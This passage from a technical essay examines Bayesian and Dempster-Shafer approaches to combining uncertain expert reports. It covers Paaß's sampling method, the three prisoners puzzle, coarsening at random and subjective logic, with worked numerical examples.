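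This lets the method handle the doctor's incoherent figures of 50 per cent for pain, 80 per cent for fever among those with pain and 30 per cent for fever overall. No distribution satisfies all three, but every distribution gives them some probability. If the investigator trusts the three figures equally, the likelihood is highest when 45 per cent of patients have pain, 78 per cent of those have a fever and nobody else does, which puts the overall fever rate at 35 per cent. If the overall fever figure came from ten times as many cases as the others, the best fit moves to 41, 76 and 31 per cent, because the less reliable figures are adjusted more.

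### Sampling possible worlds

The posterior is a distribution over lists of 2^k numbers, and with 40 propositions each list has about a trillion entries. Paaß therefore represents p by a sample of n worlds, in which a proposition's probability is the share of worlds where it holds. He changes the sample step by step with the Metropolis algorithm, a standard simulation method:

1. Start with any sample X of n worlds.
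2. Propose a small change, such as switching one proposition from false to true in one world. Call the result Y.
3. Accept the change with probability min[1, P(reports | Y) / P(reports | X)]. Otherwise keep X.
4. Repeat many times and record the quantities of interest along the way.

The sampler always accepts a change that fits the reports better, and accepts one that fits them half as well half the time. In the long run it visits each sample in proportion to its posterior probability. Step 3 in the paper has another misprint, "max" instead of "min". With "max", the sampler would accept every change and the reports would have no influence.

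If the reports are hard to reconcile, the sampler can take a long time to settle. Paaß speeds it up with simulated annealing, raising the likelihood to a power β that starts well below 1 and rises gradually to 1. This has the same effect as multiplying every expert's number of cases by β, so the sampler begins as if the experts knew little. If β kept rising without limit, the sampler would end at the distributions with the highest likelihood.

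The proposal step also determines the prior. If every change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the prior is constant over samples and not, as Paaß states, constant over p, because far more samples correspond to some values of p than to others. With one proposition and 200 worlds, a single sample makes the proposition true everywhere, and about 9 × 10^58 samples make it true in exactly half the worlds. Flipping worlds at random would thus give a prior with about a 95 per cent chance that the proposition's probability lies between 0.43 and 0.57.

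In his experiments he avoided this by making the proposition's overall probability go up or down with equal chance, which gives every value from 0 to 1 the same prior weight. He did this separately for each proposition and noted that conditional probabilities then have uniform priors as well, which is true of each one individually. But because he picked the worlds to change at random, the propositions are nearly independent under the prior. If two propositions each hold in half of the 200 worlds, the probability of one given the other lies between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95 per cent of the time. An expert who gives a figure for p(A) therefore also shifts p(A | B), even if nobody has said anything about B.

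Paaß himself wrote that the properties of different "noninformative" priors still needed study. The choice of prior matters more as the number of worlds grows. Diaconis and Wang (2021), in *Discussion of 'A Gibbs sampler for a class of random convex polytopes'*, give two examples using the 365 days of the year. If all birthdays are equally likely, a group needs 23 people for an even chance that two share a birthday. Under a uniform prior over all distributions of birthdays, it needs 16. For an even chance that every day is somebody's birthday, it needs about 2,287 people in the first case and 191,844 in the second.

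### The two test networks

Paaß tried the method on a small inference network in which two symptoms, A and B, affect two outcomes, C and D, through uncertain rules that form a cycle. Experts supplied the probabilities, which the investigator assumed were accurate to within 0.1 or 0.2 in 90 per cent of cases. The sample had 200 worlds. He ran the sampler first without one of the figures, p(A | B) = 0.7, and then with it. The table gives the posterior median of three conditional probabilities, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

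| Probability of D given | Without the added figure | With the added figure |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.781 (0.589–0.906) | 0.765 (0.550–0.845) |
| not B | 0.486 (0.259–0.629) | 0.330 (0.183–0.498) |
| neither A nor B | 0.347 (0.098–0.593) | 0.120 (0.019–0.339) |

Paaß thought the main lesson was that the spreads are wide. A method that gave only the figure 0.347 would not show that values from 0.1 to 0.6 fit the experts' statements reasonably well. The spread comes partly from the sample. The medians put the probability of "neither A nor B" at about 0.067 before the new figure, so only about 13 worlds in a plain sample of 200 give any information about the last row. Paaß's remedy for rare conditions is to include more such worlds and give each a lower weight.

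The fall from 0.347 to 0.120 is odd if the figure he added was p(A | B) = 0.7, as he says. Adding up the medians he reports for the 16 worlds shows that p(A | B) was already about 0.77 without the figure and rose to about 0.81 with it, away from 0.7. Meanwhile p(not A | not B) went from 0.33 to 0.69, which fits an added report of p(not A | not B) = 0.7 much better. Sums of medians are only approximate, but the gap is too large for that to explain. The method can evidently take in a new figure, but the example is not good evidence of what p(A | B) = 0.7 does to this network.

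He then added p(B | not A) = 0.3, which was inconsistent with the other figures. He compared each expert's figure with its posterior mean to find the one most inconsistent with the others, and identified p(A | B) = 0.7.

The last test was a randomly generated network with 40 propositions, more than 400 uncertain restrictions relating up to four propositions each, and many loops. The sampler reached a stationary state within two minutes on an IBM 3093 mainframe. Paaß called the result plausible because simulated annealing generally converges well. He did not compare it with a known correct answer, so the run shows that the method is computationally feasible at this size, but not that it is accurate.

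### Masses as reports

For the running example, Paaß treats the masses 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 as four measurements of the unknown probability distribution p = (p₁, p₂, p₃). He splits each world's probability among the focal sets that contain that world, in unknown proportions α. The table is the matrix he calls H(α), and the reported masses equal H(α) times p.

| Reported mass | Share of p₁ | Share of p₂ | Share of p₃ |
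|---|---|---|---|
| {W1}: 0.3 | α₁₁ | 0 | 0 |
| {W3}: 0.1 | 0 | 0 | α₃₁ |
| {W2, W3}: 0.4 | 0 | α₂₁ | α₃₂ |
| whole frame: 0.2 | 1 − α₁₁ | 1 − α₂₁ | 1 − α₃₁ − α₃₂ |

For instance, if W1 is a disease, α₁₁ is the share of its cases that the source identifies exactly instead of reporting "don't know". Paaß sets the likelihood to a positive constant if some valid α turns p into the reported masses, and to zero otherwise.

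The set of distributions with positive likelihood follows row by row:

- W1 is the only contributor to the mass of 0.3, so p₁ is at least 0.3.
- Similarly, p₃ is at least 0.1.
- The mass of 0.4 has to come from what W2 and W3 have left after that 0.1, so p₂ + p₃ is at least 0.5 and p₁ is at most 0.5.

Paaß requires only that each α lie between 0 and 1, but the bottom-right entry must also be nonnegative. Otherwise, p₁ could be as high as 0.6. Together, these constraints give a quadrilateral with corners (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.3, 0, 0.7), which is exactly the set of compatible distributions.

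Paaß concludes that with a constant prior the posterior is also constant over this set. For a given p₁, the value of p₃ can range from 0.1 to 1 − p₁, an interval of length 0.9 − p₁. Averaging over p₁ from 0.3 to 0.5 with these lengths as weights gives a posterior mean of about (0.393, 0.253, 0.353).

The pignistic transform gives (0.367, 0.267, 0.367), which is a different kind of centre. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out that the pignistic probability is identical to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains of cooperation. This links it to the orderings in Kyburg's proof, which gave each mass to whichever member of its set came first in a list of the worlds. Each of the six possible lists produces a corner of the quadrilateral. The corners with p₁ = 0.3 come up twice each and the other two once, and the average of the six is the pignistic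 probability. The mean of the flat posterior is instead an average over the whole area.

### Why the posterior is not flat

Paaß says that his likelihood becomes a measurement distribution "after proper normalization". He does not carry out this normalisation, which would remove the flatness. A measurement distribution must spread a total probability of 1 over all the reports that a given p could produce, and some values of p can produce a wider range of reports than others.

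For a fixed p, the mass on {W1} can be anything from 0 to p₁. The mass on {W3} can be any r from 0 to p₃, and the mass on {W2, W3} can then be anything from 0 to p₂ + p₃ − r. The whole frame takes the remainder. The volume of this set of reports is

V(p) = p₁ × ∫ (p₂ + p₃ − r) dr, with r from 0 to p₃, which equals p₁ p₃ (p₂ + p₃/2).

If all the reports that p can produce are equally probable, each has density 1/V(p), where V(p) is the volume of the set of those reports. With a constant prior, the posterior is proportional to this density.

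| Corner | V(p) | Density 1/V(p) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.0195 | 51.3 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.0225 | 44.4 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.0625 | 16.0 |
| (0.3, 0, 0.7) | 0.0735 | 13.6 |

The lowest density, 13.5, is at (1/3, 0, 2/3), so the posterior varies by a factor of 3.8 over the quadrilateral. The posterior favours small values of p₃. If p₃ were large, the source could have put a large mass on {W3}, and a mass of only 0.1 would be one of many possibilities. The range of possible reports would be much smaller if p₃ were just 0.1.

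An investigator could still choose a measurement distribution that gives these particular masses the same density under every compatible p and adjusts the densities of other reports so that the total probability is still 1. This cannot work for all reports at once. For example, the distribution (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) can produce every report that (0.4, 0.55, 0.05) can, as well as others, including our example. If each report had the same density under every distribution that can produce it, the shared reports would have total probability 1 under both distributions, leaving no probability for the extra reports.

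Another choice that sounds neutral is to treat all values of the shares α as equally probable. The posterior then falls to zero along the edge p₃ = 0.1, where the density in the table above is highest, because reaching that edge requires the source to identify every single case of W3. The means for the four calculations are:

| Method | W1 | W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat posterior | 0.393 | 0.253 | 0.353 |
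| All possible reports equally probable | 0.395 | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| All shares α equally probable | 0.374 | 0.282 | 0.344 |
| Pignistic transform | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.367 |

The first three methods give the same bounds, but anything more specific depends on assumptions about how the source turns cases into reports.

Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data would only narrow a quantity down to a region. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows that in such problems the data determine the region, and the prior alone determines the shape of the Bayesian posterior inside it. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* (2010) points out that flatness over the region does not carry over to single quantities. If we accept the flat posterior for our example, p₁ has a 55 per cent chance of being below 0.4,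 because the quadrilateral is wider on that side.

Smets (2013), in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities*, derives beliefs about the next case from partial knowledge of p, without a second-order density. He starts from the principle that someone who knows the chance of an event should believe in the event to that degree, adds some symmetry requirements, and obtains masses from them. If the chance of success is known only to lie between a and b, success gets belief a and plausibility b, and the pignistic probability is the midpoint.

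With three outcomes, the beliefs from Smets's method can depend on how finely the frame divides the outcomes. Suppose the true distribution over A, B and C is either (0.5, 0, 0.5) or (0.5, 0.5, 0). Smets's masses are 1/3 on {A}, 1/6 each on {A, B} and {A, C}, and 1/3 on {B, C}. The belief in A is only 1/3, even though its chance is known to be exactly 0.5, and it would be 0.5 if the frame listed only "A" and "not A". The pignistic probabilities are still sensible. They are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), halfway between the two candidates, and the method needs no prior over distributions to reach them.

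### Combining several mass functions

In the measurement model, a second mass function is a second measurement of the same p. Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihoods, so only distributions compatible with both mass functions remain possible. The second source in the earlier example, which put 0.5 on {W1, W2} and 0.5 on the whole frame, only adds the condition that p₃ is at most 0.5. The lower bounds on p₂ and p₃ do not change, whereas Dempster's rule changed the corresponding beliefs.

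*Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer In Evidential Reasoning* (Fung and Chong, 2013), a 1985 paper that went online much later, compares the two approaches on a die. One sensor detects only whether a throw is odd or even, and over many throws it reports half of each. Another detects only whether a throw is small (1 to 3) or large (4 to 6), and over a different set of throws it also reports half of each. Fung and Chong put a uniform prior on all distributions whose probabilities are multiples of one sixth and updated it by Bayes' theorem. In the limit of many throws, only the 30 distributions that satisfy both conditions remained. They include a fair die and a die that lands only on 1 or 4. Averaged over the 30, the probability of a 2 is 1/9.

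They then turned each sensor's record into a mass function, with 0.5 on each half of the faces, and applied Dempster's rule. The number 2 is the only face that is both small and even, so it received a mass of 0.25, as did 5, the only face that is both large and odd. The sets {1, 3} and {4, 6} also received 0.25 each. Nothing in the data justifies an exact probability of 0.25 for a 2, and on a fair die the probability is 1/6.

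Fung and Chong blamed the rule's requirement that evidence be distinct and independent, since all the throws come from one die. The Bayesian calculation only needs the throws to be independent given the die's probabilities. Fung and Chong admitted that the comparison was a little unfair to Dempster-Shafer theory, because the problem is essentially statistical estimation. But using masses to describe an unknown distribution is also an estimation problem, and the rule gives the wrong answer for it.

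Paaß also allows the masses, treated so far as exact, to be proportions in a finite sample, with the sample size as a measure of their reliability. In the example, a sample of ten would mean that the source reported "W1" three times, "W3" once, "W2 or W3" four times and "don't know" twice. The likelihood is then multinomial, the version of the binomial for more than two outcomes, and it falls gradually outside the quadrilateral instead of dropping to zero at the edge. The distribution p = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) lies outside because p₁ is below 0.3. With the best-fitting α, its likelihood is 75 per cent of the maximum for ten cases, 6 per cent for a hundred and practically zero for a thousand.

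This version also lets the method handle reports that are jointly impossible. Suppose another source puts 0.6 on {W1} and 0.4 on the whole frame. That requires p₁ to be at least 0.6, but the first source requires it to be at most 0.5. With exact readings, the product of the likelihoods is zero for every p, so no posterior exists. Dempster's rule would discard the conflicting mass of 0.3, rescale the rest and give W1 a belief of 0.6, and the new masses would not show that there had been a conflict.

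Paaß advises giving every combination of p and report at least a small positive likelihood, which finite samples do automatically. If both sources had the same number of cases, the likelihood is highest at p₁ = 0.55, and if the second had three times as many, at 0.575. The lower this maximum is relative to a perfect fit, the more the reports contradict each other. With ten cases each, the likelihood at the best compromise is 90 per cent of what a perfect fit to both reports would give, so the disagreement could easily be chance. With a thousand cases each, it is about 0.004 per cent, and the investigator should suspect that the sources are not measuring the same thing.

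### Sampling when there are many worlds

With three worlds, the integrals are simple enough to do by hand. With more, the compatible distributions form a polytope, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. For K worlds it can have as many as 2^K − 2 facets, which is more than a million when K = 20. An investigator can draw points uniformly from the polytope and weight each by a likelihood such as 1/V(p).

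Uniform sampling from polytopes is an active field because volume computation and systems biology also need it. *Polytope Sampling at the Speed of Isoperimetry* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fastest method so far for polytopes with about as many walls as dimensions. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of walls m, whereas the classic Dikin walk needs roughly m times the square of the dimension. Each step also takes longer when there are more walls, so the total time grows with the square of m. If the walls far outnumber the dimensions, older random walks are faster, because their total time is only proportional to m. Even so, a million walls make sampling slow on a large frame unless the mass function has few focal sets, in which case most of the walls are redundant.

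Dempster's own statistical method, from the 1960s, also produces polytopes of distributions, but the polytopes are random and have no density inside them. The data are counts of K categories, and the unknown is the vector θ of their probabilities. With three categories, the possible vectors θ form a triangle. The true θ divides this triangle into three smaller ones whose areas are in the proportions θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. Each observation comes from a random point u in the triangle, and the smaller triangle that contains u determines the category. The statistician sees the category but not u, and each possible u is compatible with a certain set of vectors θ. For N observations the sets must overlap, so the statistician keeps only the combinations of points for which they do. Each combination leaves a polytope of possible θ, and the belief in a claim is the probability that this polytope lies inside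 the region where the claim is true.

This amounts to Dempster's rule applied to N observations, and for fifty years it was too hard to compute in general. In 1971 Dempster suggested the problem to Persi Diaconis, then a beginning graduate student, as a possible thesis topic, but it did not work out. Jacob, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *A Gibbs sampler for a class of random convex polytopes*, a paper that Dempster co-wrote, solved it with a simulation that redraws the hidden points one category at a time:

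1. Start from any θ and draw a hidden point for each observation in the matching piece of the triangle.
2. Remove the points that belong to category k. Among the θ that the other points allow, find the one with the largest k-th probability.
3. Draw new points for category k uniformly from the piece that this θ defines, which guarantees that the sets still overlap.
4. Move on to the next category, and keep cycling.

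Step 2 is a small linear programme, or equivalently a search for shortest paths in a network with K nodes. For two categories with counts N₁ and N₂, Diaconis and Wang proved that each cycle multiplies the distance to the right distribution by exactly N₁N₂ / ((N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)). With 50 observations in each category, reducing this distance tenfold takes about 58 cycles.

Jacob and colleagues show that the random polytope contains a given θ with probability proportional to the usual likelihood, θ₁ to the power N₁ times θ₂ to the power N₂ and so on. If the statistician has a full prior, each draw from it is a single point, and Dempster's rule keeps the draws that fall inside the random polytope. The kept draws therefore follow the Bayesian posterior exactly. Dempster's rule also works with a prior on only some of the categories, whereas Bayes' theorem needs a full prior.

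Without a full prior, the answer depends on the mechanism assumed to have generated the data. Jacob and colleagues describe two mechanisms that give a binomial count the same probabilities but lead to different random intervals for θ, and therefore different beliefs, whereas a Bayesian would get the same posterior from both. Williams (2021), in *Discussion of "A Gibbs sampler for a class of random convex polytopes"*, praised the algorithm but doubted that it would extend beyond counts, because it relies on the hidden points and θ belonging to the same space.

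Changing the mechanism can also make the computation much faster. In *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Lawrence, Murph and colleagues (2024) use a mechanism whose random polytopes come directly from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors. On a genetics example with four categories, their method took 0.06 seconds, compared with 33 seconds for the sampler of Jacob and colleagues. On a six-by-six table, it took under two seconds, while Jacob and colleagues' sampler had not finished after two days. To get this speed, they choose the order of the categories after seeing the data, a step they call somewhat ad hoc.

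All of these methods start from observations that name a single category. According to Jacob and colleagues, one advantage of Dempster's framework is that imprecise observations, such as "W2 or W3", can enter as sets without any assumption about the coarsening mechanism, the process that decides which set gets reported. Paaß's model has to make such an assumption through α, and in the example the choice of assumption changed the posterior means by up to 0.05.

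## How the report came to be made

Paaß's shares α matter much more when the question concerns a single case, such as which disease one patient has. Statisticians call a full set of these shares a coarsening mechanism. For each world w and each set A that contains w, it gives the probability α(A | w) that the source reports A when w is the true world. For each w, these probabilities sum to 1 because the source always reports something. If w lies outside A, α(A | w) is zero because the reports are true.

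When the source reports A, Bayes' theorem gives

P(w | the source reports A) = α(A | w) P(w) / Σ α(A | w′) P(w′), over all w′ in A.

The likelihood of w is therefore α(A | w). Simply conditioning on A, which means dropping the worlds outside A and rescaling the rest, treats every world in A as equally likely to produce the report. Jaeger (2011), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, warns against confusing the fact that an event happened with the fact that someone observed it.

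*Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a fair die in secret and then announces either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". If the roll is 3 or 4, both announcements are true and a coin toss decides between them. If you hear "1 to 4", conditioning on the roll being from 1 to 4 gives 3 a probability of 1/4, but the right probability is 1/6. In 6,000 rolls, a 1 or a 2 comes up about 2,000 times and always leads to "1 to 4". A 3 or a 4 also comes up about 2,000 times, but leads to "1 to 4" only half the time. So of about 3,000 announcements of "1 to 4", about 500 follow a 3.

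### The three prisoners

The same problem underlies a well-known puzzle that Shafer tells. One of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will die, each with probability 1/3, and the other two will go free. The guard knows who will die but may not tell Art anything about his fate. Art persuades him to name another prisoner who will go free, and the guard truthfully says "Carl". Art already knew that at least one of the other two would go free, so he seems to have learned nothing about himself. Yet if he conditions on "Carl will go free", his probability of dying rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would have risen by the same amount if the guard had said "Bob".

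The remedy is to write down the guard's mechanism. If Bob is to die, the guard has to name Carl, and if Carl is to die, he has to name Bob. He has a choice only if Art is to die. Let q be the chance that he then names Carl. The answer "Carl" amounts to a report of the set {Art, Bob}, with likelihood q if Art is to die and 1 if Bob is. Hence

P(Art dies | guard names Carl) = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q).

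If the guard names Bob, the same calculation gives (1 − q) / (2 − q).

| q | Chance that the guard names Carl | Art's risk after "Carl" | Art's risk after "Bob" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.2 | 0.429 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0 |

A guard with q = 0 avoids Carl's name whenever he can, so if he says it, Bob will die and Art is safe. With q = 1/2, Art's risk stays at 1/3 after either answer, and Bob's rises to 2/3 after "Carl". For any q, Art's risks after the two answers average to 1/3 when weighted by how often the guard gives each answer. The Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a door that hides no prize, has the same structure, with Art corresponding to the door the contestant first picked.

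Most people who solve the puzzle choose q = 1/2. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, point out that this choice looks natural but nothing in the story supports it. Without it, Art can conclude only that his risk after hearing "Carl" lies between 0 and 1/2.

Belief functions seem to suit this situation, since they allow Art to leave the guard's preference open. His frame lists pairs, each made up of the man who dies and the man the guard names. The masses are:

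- 1/3 on {Art dies and the guard names Bob, Art dies and the guard names Carl}
- 1/3 on {Bob dies and the guard names Carl}
- 1/3 on {Carl dies and the guard names Bob}

Dempster conditioning on "the guard names Carl" shrinks the first set to a single pair, leaves the second unchanged and discards the third. Rescaling gives Art's death and Bob's death 1/2 each. Belief and plausibility are now equal, so Art appears to know his risk exactly. His risk also comes out at 1/2 if the guard names Bob. But the compatible distributions include every value of q. Conditioning each one separately, as Fagin and Halpern propose, gives an interval from 0 to 1/2 for Art's risk.

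Gong and Meng show that the figure of 1/2 requires q = 1 after "Carl" and q = 0 after "Bob", and no guard can have both. Someone who bets on such beliefs is certain to lose money. Before the guard speaks, Art values a ticket that pays £1 if he dies at 33 pence, so he would sell it for 35. After either answer he values it at 50 pence, so he would buy it back for 49 and lose 14 pence overall, whoever dies.

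Pearl argued, without appealing to betting, that if Art would believe something to degree 1/2 whether he heard "Carl" or "Bob", he should believe it to degree 1/2 before he hears anything. A prisoner who acted on Dempster's rule might make no attempt to escape until he had questioned the guard, and then try to escape regardless of the answer.

Some defenders of belief functions accepted the 1/2. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade reasoned that Art began with three equally likely possibilities and now has two. Pearl replied that the two are no longer equally likely, since the guard could have named Bob and did not. He imagined a thousand guards, none aware of the others, all naming the same man. With only ten guards who each toss a fair coin when they have a choice, Art's risk after all ten name Carl is 1 in 1,025, but Dempster's rule still gives 1/2. Pearl thought the two possibilities should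 still differ in probability even if Art has no idea how the guards choose. They do if Art puts a probability on the guards' habits. If every guard has the same probability q of naming Carl when there is a choice, and Art thinks every value of q equally likely, his risk is 1/12. But if he puts no probabilities on q and doesn't rule out q = 1, when all ten would name Carl anyway, the upper limit on his risk remains 1/2.

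### Shafer's protocols and Pearl's objection

Shafer blamed the puzzle on a missing protocol, his term for the rules that fix in advance what a person can learn and in what order. A card player has one, because the rules of the game determine which card turns up next. Art has one only if his model includes the guard's possible answers and their probabilities. He should condition on "the guard says that Carl will go free", not just on "Carl will go free". Shafer thinks that if Art has no evidence about q, he has no good Bayesian argument.

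Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, counted how few events an observer can condition on under a protocol. Three yes-or-no observations in a fixed order have 8 possible outcomes, and so 256 events, or sets of outcomes. Before the last answer arrives, the observer can be in only 7 states of knowledge. Bayesians usually reply that people should condition on everything they have learned, including the fact that they learned it. Shafer argues that this concedes his point, because conditioning this way requires a probability model of the whole learning process, which people often cannot supply.

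In 1992 Shafer had proposed a looser requirement, under which conditioning can be persuasive without a protocol if the choice of information is not systematically biased. The guard's choice is biased in this way because every set he can report includes Art. Shafer admitted that he could not define "systematically biased" precisely without specifying a random mechanism for choosing the set, which would amount to a protocol.

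He applied a similar test to Dempster's rule. The coded messages pass it because the senders do not know the codes. In the prison, however, the victim is chosen at random. Shafer calls the compatibility relation in such a case permanent, because the random draw determines the true answer every time the story repeats. Betty's relation was transitory. When one item of evidence has a permanent relation, the other must meet the whole requirement of being unbiased, and the guard's answer cannot. Shafer therefore concluded that Dempster's rule does not apply to the puzzle. He thought the rule might be appropriate if the three thirds had come from a transitory relation.

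Pearl saw no practical test for this distinction and tried several readings of it on the puzzle. If a transitory relation depends on what the source said, the guard's answer already creates one. If it varies by chance, the guard could be only partly honest, and the strange result would remain. Pearl also considered a version in which the thirds came from three pieces of incriminating evidence, one against each prisoner, instead of a random draw. That would seem to make the rule legitimate, yet Art's belief would still jump to 1/2. Pearl invited Shafer to supply a test that would forbid the rule in the prison puzzle but allow it in practical work.

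I think most readers would agree that Pearl has the stronger argument about the labels, because knowing how the victim was picked does not tell Art how the guard picks names.

  

Pearl and Shafer agreed, though, that how the guard chooses matters. Pearl said that Bayesians regard protocols as useful tools and that assuming a reasonable one is better than pretending there is none. Shafer lacked an exact definition of an unbiased choice, and statisticians who work with incomplete data had just produced one.

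### Coarsening at random

In 1991 Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin identified the condition under which an analyst can ignore the mechanism. A mechanism satisfies coarsening at random if α(A | w) is the same for every world w in A. Call the common value π. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(w | the source reports A) = π P(w) / (π Σ P(w′)) = P(w) / P(A),

which is ordinary conditioning on A. The converse also holds. If conditioning on A gives the right answer, α(A | w) must be equal for all worlds in A that have positive probability.

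In their 2003 article *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern asked how often coarsening at random can hold. It always holds if the possible reports do not overlap, as when a questionnaire asks for a decade of birth, because each world can then produce only one report. They proved that only non-overlapping reports guarantee it. If the source sometimes reports each of two overlapping sets, the condition holds only if the overlap has probability 0 or 1. In the prison, the sets {Art, Bob} and {Art, Carl} overlap in Art, whose probability is 1/3. Coarsening at random would require q = 1 for one answer and q = 0 for the other, which is impossible. Dempster's rule relied on the same pair of values.

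The difficulty disappears if the guard tosses a fair coin to choose between the two men who will go free, even if one of them is Art. Each of the three possible reports then has probability 1/2 under each world it contains. If the guard says "Carl", Art's risk is 1/2. This is no longer paradoxical, because Art also has a one-in-three chance of hearing his own name, which would bring his risk down to 0. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, analyse this arrangement of three pairs and show that the coin has to be fair.

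A more robust mechanism uses sensors. Each sensor divides the frame into sets that do not overlap. Someone picks a sensor at random, without regard to the truth, and the sensor reports the set that contains the true world. For example, one thermometer might read to the nearest degree and another to the nearest ten. Shafer had mentioned the same procedure as an example of an unbiased choice. Jaeger argues that it is the most reasonable way to satisfy the condition, because it is the only one that is robust in a natural sense.

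Gill and Grünwald found a recipe for all the other mechanisms. It starts with a list of sets, with repeats allowed, in which every world belongs to exactly k of the sets. The mechanism then reports one of the k sets that contain the true world, each with probability 1/k. The three pairs are the case k = 2. As the number of worlds increases, k can grow as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, reaching 34 for some mechanisms on nine worlds and 10,946 on twenty-one. Gill and Grünwald doubt that natural processes work this way, and they expect mechanisms outside the sensor type to be very rare in practice.

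Nobody can tell from the reports alone whether the condition holds. Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved in 1997 that some model with coarsening at random fits any frequencies of reports exactly. Grünwald and Halpern add that the model may have to give probability zero to worlds that everyone considered possible. If guards say "Carl" half the time and "Bob" half the time, the condition fits the record exactly, provided the prisoner who asks never dies.

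The question matters in medicine. In a drug trial, some patients drop out before the final blood-pressure reading, so the source reports the whole frame for them. The analyst can estimate the drug's effect from the patients who stayed if the dropouts resemble them. Grünwald and Halpern cite a study in which physicians judged that the effect was very different in the two groups.

They also extended the condition to Jeffrey's rule, where the report is a list of new probabilities for sets that divide up the frame. The rule is correct if, within each of those sets, every world is equally likely to lead to that list. This requirement is even stricter.

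### What the masses leave open

The running example shows how much a mass function omits. Suppose a source reports one set of possible diseases for each patient, and over many patients it reports "W1" in 30 per cent of cases, "W3" in 10 per cent, "W2 or W3" in 40 per cent and "don't know" in 20 per cent. If the next patient's report is "W2 or W3", a Bayesian needs six numbers to work out the probability of W2. Two are for the frequencies of the diseases and four are for the reporting mechanism (one for W1, one for W2 and two for W3), but the masses supply only three of the six.

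Each row of the following table reproduces the masses exactly.

| Frequencies of W1, W2, W3 | α({W2, W3} given W2) | α({W2, W3} given W3) | Probability of W2 after "W2 or W3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.367, 0.267, 0.367 | 0.75 | 0.545 | 0.5 |
| 0.375, 0, 0.625 | any value | 0.64 | 0 |

The middle row comes from dividing every mass equally, as the pignistic transform does. This requires the source to give the vague report in 75 per cent of W2 cases but only 55 per cent of W3 cases, so the equal division is less impartial than it looks.

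Coarsening at random does worse here. When the disease is W2, the source can report only "W2 or W3" or "don't know", so the probabilities of those two reports must sum to 1. Coarsening at random requires them to be the same when the disease is W3. That leaves no probability for reporting "W3" by itself, yet the source does so in a tenth of all cases. The condition can therefore hold only if W2 has frequency zero, as in the last row. An analyst who adopted it because it seemed neutral would have to conclude that nobody has W2.

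Anyone who writes down a measurement distribution for such a source is therefore supplying the missing numbers, whether or not they mean to. The numbers could come from records of patients whose disease later became known, or from knowledge of how the test works. Otherwise the analyst has to choose them by judgement, and can at least try several values to see how much the answer changes.

Van Ommen and colleagues get a single answer when nobody knows the mechanism by treating updating as a game. An opponent picks the mechanism that makes the truth hardest to predict, and the player chooses probabilities that limit the expected penalty for poor predictions. In the prison, Art gives himself 1/3 and the unnamed man 2/3, which makes his expected penalty the same for every q. For the die, the method gives 1/6 to the number 3 after "1 to 4". Both results match what a fair coin would give, although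 the method does not assume one. In some similar games, however, two standard ways of scoring predictions lead to different probabilities. The method also requires the probability of each world before the report, which the masses in the running example do not fix either.

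## Mass functions turned into Beta and Dirichlet distributions

One common way to supply the missing numbers is to treat the masses as counts of past observations, which determine a second-order distribution of a standard shape. Fung and Chong worked with such distributions in 1985 under the name "metaprobability". In their simplest example, someone who knows nothing about a coin gives every chance of heads between 0 and 1 the same metaprobability, while someone who thinks the coin is probably fair has a metaprobability that peaks at 0.5. Both give heads a probability of 0.5, so ordinary probability doesn't distinguish their beliefs.

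Each report updates the metaprobability by Bayes' theorem. When a sensor shows only that a die came up odd, the likelihood of a candidate distribution is p(1) + p(3) + p(5). Fung and Chong did the calculation on a grid of candidate distributions and named computation as a potential drawback. For a die, the grid has 462 points if the probabilities are multiples of 1/6 and 33,649 if they are multiples of 1/18. Beta and Dirichlet distributions avoid the grid because a few numbers describe the whole distribution, and each new observation adds 1 to one of them. Adding 1 works only if every observation identifies a single outcome, which "odd" does not.

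### Opinions as counts

Since 1997, the computer scientist Audun Jøsang has developed this idea into a calculus called subjective logic. Its basic object is an opinion about a yes-or-no proposition, with a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u that sum to 1. These three numbers form a mass function with b on {true}, d on {false} and u on the whole frame. An opinion also has a base rate a, the probability that applies when there is no evidence.

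Suppose someone has seen r cases in which the proposition held and s in which it did not. Subjective logic sets

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With no cases, u is 1; after two cases it is 0.5, and after 98 it is 0.02. Solving for the counts gives r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u. The matching second-order distribution is a Beta distribution, the standard family for an unknown proportion. Its density at x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1), with α = r + 2a and β = s + 2(1 − a). Its mean is α / (α + β).

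If b = 0.6, d = 0.1, u = 0.3 and the base rate a is 0.5, the counts are r = 4 and s = 0.67. The distribution is then Beta(5, 1.67), with mean 5/6.67 = 0.75. The shortcut b + au gives the same mean, which is also the pignistic probability because the base rate is 0.5.

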